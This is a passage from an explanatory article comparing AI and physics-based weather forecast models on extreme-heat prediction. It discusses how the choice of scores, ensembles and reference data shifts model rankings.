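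Comparing ECMWF's two models shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The physics model had a higher hit rate than every AI model at all six lead times. At ten days its hit rate was about 30% higher than that of AIFS, the best AI model on this measure, but its equitable threat score was only 11% higher. At 15 days the two models' equitable threat scores were almost equal (0.060 and 0.057). AIFS predicted only about two-thirds as much extreme heat as occurred, so it missed more than the physics model but raised fewer false alarms. The ten-day gap in equitable threat score was also much smaller than the variation between heatwaves (a standard deviation of more than 0.04 for each model).

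Decancq and colleagues also report that AIFS had the smallest temperature errors in the affected regions during the extreme heat. This result deserves less weight because of the forecaster's dilemma. When errors are measured only during extreme heat, a model that was always too warm could do well.

### Ensembles against ensembles

Comparing an AI ensemble with a physics-based ensemble is fairer. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) did this in *GenCast*, using 50 members from each system and forecasts for 2019 up to 15 days ahead. They defined extreme heat by the 99th, 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles of local temperature in 2016–2022, so the base rates were about 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They scored GenCast against ERA5 and the ECMWF ensemble against ECMWF's own starting conditions.

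Their main score for extremes was relative economic value. Like Assel and colleagues, they objected that the Brier score gives much weight to decision thresholds that don't matter in practice. For heat above the 99.99th percentile, which occurs about once in seven years at any place and time of observation, they considered a user with a cost-loss ratio of 5%. GenCast's forecasts one day ahead had 1.9 times the value of the ECMWF ensemble's for this user. GenCast also had higher value at other ratios and at five and seven days ahead.

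This difference would hardly affect AUC. When the base rate is 0.01%, calibrated forecasts can reach 5% in at most 0.2% of cases. AUC would therefore give almost no weight to users who act only when the risk is at least 5%.

The value curves show potential value, so poor calibration would lower an ensemble's curve only slightly. But GenCast also had significantly better Brier skill scores, which use the probabilities as issued, for all three heat thresholds at every lead time. Its lead on extreme heat therefore doesn't depend on which of the two scores is used, or on users correcting its probabilities.

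These results are several years old, and ECMWF has since refined its ensemble's grid, from 0.2° in 2019 to 0.1° in 2023. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compared AI ensembles, including GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and statistically corrected. The AI models again did better on probabilistic scores, even for record-breaking temperatures. The paper attributes much of the evidence that AI models underestimate record heat to how earlier comparisons were designed.

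*On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, first released in November 2025, used the ROC skill score to evaluate forecasts of the Chinese heatwave of August 2022. The forecasts, made one to ten days ahead, were scored on whether the daily maximum temperature would exceed the 99th percentile for 1990–2020. Much of the region exceeded this threshold on most days of the month, so the base rate in the sample was far above 1%. The study built 50-member ensembles from three single-forecast AI models by varying their starting conditions in four ways. It also included AIFS ENS, which ECMWF designed as an ensemble.

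One day ahead, AIFS ENS scored 0.96 and the best GraphCast ensemble 0.94. Both were significantly better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to six days ahead, but one of the FuXi ensembles was never significantly better than ECMWF's. The choice of AI model mattered much more than how it was perturbed, whether measured by the ROC skill score, the continuous ranked probability score or the root mean square error.

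Each of these ensembles also beat the single forecast from the same model. Some of that gain must be real, because the members show where the forecast is uncertain, but some probably comes from having more decision thresholds.

The Chinese result also comes from one region in one month. Worldwide in August 2022, AIFS ENS and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had the best discrimination on average, and the ensembles built from single-forecast models did worse. A GraphCast ensemble that beats the physics-based one in a persistent heatwave may not beat it elsewhere.

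### Different versions of the truth

The Chinese study scored every forecast against ERA5. Its AI models also started from ERA5, while ECMWF's physics-based ensemble started from ECMWF's operational analysis, a separate estimate of the current weather. This gives the AI models an advantage, especially in the first few days. Price and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Decancq and colleagues avoided this advantage by scoring each system against its own kind of data.

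With that solution, however, the models forecast slightly different events. In the periods that Decancq and colleagues studied, the starting conditions of the CMA and NCEP models contained about 16% more extreme heat than ERA5, and ECMWF's contained about 5% more. Decancq and colleagues still used ERA5's averages and standard deviations to define extreme heat for every model, because climatologies of the individual models weren't available. If NCEP's temperatures are always too high in some places, both its forecasts and the data used to score them will show extreme heat there, so some of its hits may come from this shared bias.

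Changing the reference data can even reverse a ranking when the models and the score stay the same. In the 2026 evaluation of record heat, AI models that had learned from ECMWF's starting conditions beat the physics-based ensemble when those conditions served as the truth. They didn't always win at the highest thresholds when scored against ERA5, but they were well ahead again when scored against weather stations, including on records. The station result should matter most to users, who experience the local temperature and not a model's estimate of it. However, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* calls for more extensive tests against stations.

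Differences in starting data and resolution can also look like differences between AI and physics-based models. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) ran Pangu-Weather from the same starting conditions as ECMWF's single forecast. They found that the two were similarly accurate, including for extremes, when compared with both ECMWF's analysis and station observations. Starting Pangu-Weather from ERA5 instead generally made its forecasts worse for about the first four days. Running ECMWF's own model on a 28 km grid instead of a 9 km one clearly worsened its two-day forecasts of temperature above the surface.

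The choice of models also limits what the comparisons show about current systems. Decancq and colleagues used version 0.2.1 of AIFS and left out AI ensembles because of limited access and computing power. Their finding that AI models correctly forecast fewer heat extremes applies to single forecasts from models whose training favoured smoothness. GenCast doesn't have the same weakness because it produces separate, realistic forecasts instead of one smooth forecast.

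### Rankings that survive a change of score

The most robust result for heat is that the best AI ensembles outperform ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast did so on relative economic value, Brier skill and the continuous ranked probability score, and AIFS ENS did so on the ROC skill score in China. The main exception occurs at the highest thresholds and comes from the reference data. Ensembles also outperform single forecasts on more than one score, but the ROC skill score makes their advantage look larger than it is.

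Rankings of single AI forecasts against single physics-based ones are much less stable. FuXi has an excellent average error but a poor hit rate. Whether HRES or GraphCast ranks higher depends on the event threshold, the region and the lead time. ECMWF's physics model beats AIFS on hit rate but not on accuracy. In the comparison of heat deaths in European cities, the ranking by temperature error similarly differed from the ranking by mortality error.

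Much of this instability arises because the studies used the event threshold as the decision threshold for every model. A health service choosing between two single forecasts could instead use past summers to find the forecast temperature at which each model best suits its cost-loss ratio, then compare the resulting expense on other summers. This comparison would no longer penalize a model merely for running too cool or favor one merely for running too warm.
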